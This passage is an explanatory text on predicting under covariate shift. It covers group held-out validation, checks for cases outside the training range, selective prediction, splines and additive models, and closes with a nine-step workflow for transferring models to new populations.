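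The number of groups limits how much such a test can show. If two models are equally good and results are independent across hospitals, one of them will win at every hospital a quarter of the time when there are three hospitals, and one time in sixteen when there are five, however many patients each hospital has. Holding out groups also leaves less varied data for training. The resulting error combines the effects of covariate shift and concept shift, which is an advantage for an analyst who only wants to know how the model will do in a new place.

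Lin and colleagues recommend choosing groups by what will change when the model is used, for example a later period if it will predict the future, or another hospital if it will be used at a new one. They advise reporting the error in each group and in the worst group, and whether the ranking of models changes between groups. If the data contain no natural groups, an analyst can hold out clusters of similar cases, as Muckley and colleagues did in the test where flexible models lost most of their advantage over a one-feature linear model.

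Sometimes the target data include a related outcome. Bargagli-Stoffi and colleagues had no financial literacy scores for the French- and German-speaking students, but they did have those students' mathematics and reading scores. An analyst can train the same kind of model to predict mathematics scores in Flanders and measure its error in the other region. This directly tests transfer, though for mathematics rather than financial literacy.

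### Is a new case inside the training region?

The simplest check compares each input with its range in the training data. It finds the cases where a forest or BART will predict as if an input were at the edge of its training range, but it also flags some cases when there is no shift. If a new case comes from the same population as $n$ training cases, a continuous input falls outside the observed range with probability $2/(n+1)$. With 1,000 training cases and independent inputs, at least one input is out of range for 5 percent of new cases if there are 28 inputs, and for 46 percent if there are 306. The share of flagged target cases is therefore hard to interpret without the share among held-out source cases for comparison.

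For linear regression, the usual check is leverage, the variance of the prediction at $x$ divided by the noise variance, which is about $x^\top\Sigma_P^{-1}x/n$. High leverage indicates an unstable prediction, but a prediction with low leverage can still be inaccurate. With a million source cases in the V-shaped example, the leverage at the right end would be negligible, but the unweighted line would still be far from the truth there.

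The classifier that supplies the weights provides another check, because it estimates the probability that a case belongs to the source. Bargagli-Stoffi and colleagues call this probability the overlap score and suggest restricting predictions to regions with adequate overlap. The score combines all the inputs, including those unrelated to the outcome, so a classifier like Tuwani and Beam's could flag most patients because of differences in record-keeping.

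A rule for withholding predictions should depend on expected error, not just rarity. In the V-shaped example, each right-hand bin has about 17 training cases, so its average has a variance of 0.06, which is small compared with the noise variance of 1. Withholding predictions wherever the density ratio is 5 would still exclude those bins, which hold five sixths of the target. Withholding makes more sense where there are no training cases and subject knowledge does not settle how the trend continues. To set a threshold, an analyst can rank held-out cases by distance from the training data and find the distance at which the model stops beating a simple default, such as the training average.

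*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) describes a more formal method, which releases only some predictions and keeps a chosen measure of risk below a set limit. Under covariate shift, it uses density ratios estimated by a classifier. The method controlled the risk in simulations with three kinds of shift, two of them strongly nonlinear. An analyst needs a separate rule for inputs that cannot occur in the source distribution.

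### Models between a line and a forest

Lin and colleagues propose comparing models in order of complexity: the training average, a linear model, an additive model, a model with a few interactions, and then trees, kernels and more flexible methods. The additive model and the model with a few interactions can fit a bend without estimating every region separately.

A spline is a curve made of simple pieces that join at chosen points, called knots. The simplest kind is a broken line. The next table gives the broken line's excess error on the target in the worked example, with 500 source cases and no weighting unless stated. Its variance is calculated with the same trace formula as the straight line's.

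| Model | Truth is the V | Truth is $-x$ |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.046 | 0.008 |
| Straight line, fully weighted | 0.030 | 0.013 |
| Broken line, knot at 0.5 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| Broken line, knots at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| Four bins | 0.026 | 0.026 |

One well-placed knot removes the bias while adding little variance, and it helps much more than weighting. Three knots still do better than the four bins for both true functions. The comparison favors the splines because a knot falls exactly on the corner of the V, and a misplaced knot would leave some bias. Splines suit an analyst who expects a few inputs to have curved effects and has enough source cases on both sides of each knot.

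An additive model fits one curve per input and adds the curves up. With ten inputs and four bins for each, a model of all combinations would have about a million cells, while an additive model has 31 coefficients. It also needs less overlap between source and target because, like a sum of trees, it can predict for a combination of inputs that the source lacks, provided the effects add. This may partly explain why the explainable boosting machine, which is an additive model, was the most accurate after the move between Dresden and Boston.

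When the target inputs extend beyond the source inputs, a linear trend with a flexible correction is often a sensible choice. The analyst fits a linear regression, trains a forest or boosted trees on its residuals, and adds the two predictions. The sum can follow any shape inside the training range, but outside it the correction stays constant, so the prediction keeps the slope of the line. In the earlier example with training inputs on $[0,1]$, target inputs on $[1,2]$ and the truth $x^2$, the error is 1.03 for the combination, 1.34 for the line and 2.53 for a flat continuation. If the truth instead levels off at 1, the flat continuation has no error and the combination has an error of 0.33.

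In the combined model, regularising the correction pulls predictions towards the line, whereas regularising an ordinary forest pulls them towards the training average. Pulling towards the line is better if the trend is real and worse if the trend comes only from the source's distribution of inputs, as with the V.

### An order of steps

1. Find out how both populations recorded each input, and drop or repair inputs whose meaning differs. None of the methods for covariate shift corrects for such differences. In the pairs of populations where Liu and colleagues found large losses, concept shift was usually the main cause.

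2. Look for inputs that never vary in the source and for target cases beyond the source range. In the lottery study, the few pools in which the larger prize never varied caused much of the forest's excess error.

3. Train the source-or-target classifier on inputs that plausibly affect the outcome, and compute the effective sample size. If it is very small, weighted fits and weighted validation scores will both be too noisy to use, as the example with ten shifted inputs shows.

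4. Fit models in order of complexity, starting with the training average, which beat both the line and the ten bins on the V. Include any feature that theory suggests, like the product of a fish's dimensions that helped a straight line to predict weight.

5. Compare the models on random splits and on held-out groups, and tune them on the held-out groups if there are enough of them. In the lottery study, tuning on whole pools narrowed the range of the forest's errors, while tuning within a pool made transfer worse.

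6. Plot the predictions of the best few models beyond the source data. Models with the same source error can diverge there, as the neural networks trained on $|x|$ did. Choose between them by what is known about the subject, such as whether an effect should level off.

7. Weight the training data if the chosen model is visibly too simple, the source covers the target and the effective sample size is adequate. Try partial weights as well as full ones. In the birth-weight data, averaging over different strengths did better than either extreme. For a flexible model with good coverage, start without weights.

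8. Decide in advance which cases will get no prediction, with a threshold tested on held-out groups. The width of BART's intervals is a poor basis for this decision, because they hardly widen outside the training data.

9. Fix the candidate models, including a linear one, before target outcomes arrive, and then compare them on those outcomes, as Lin and colleagues advise. Afterwards, add the new cases to the training data. In Zamolodtchikov's theory, even a target sample much smaller than the source can lower the error.
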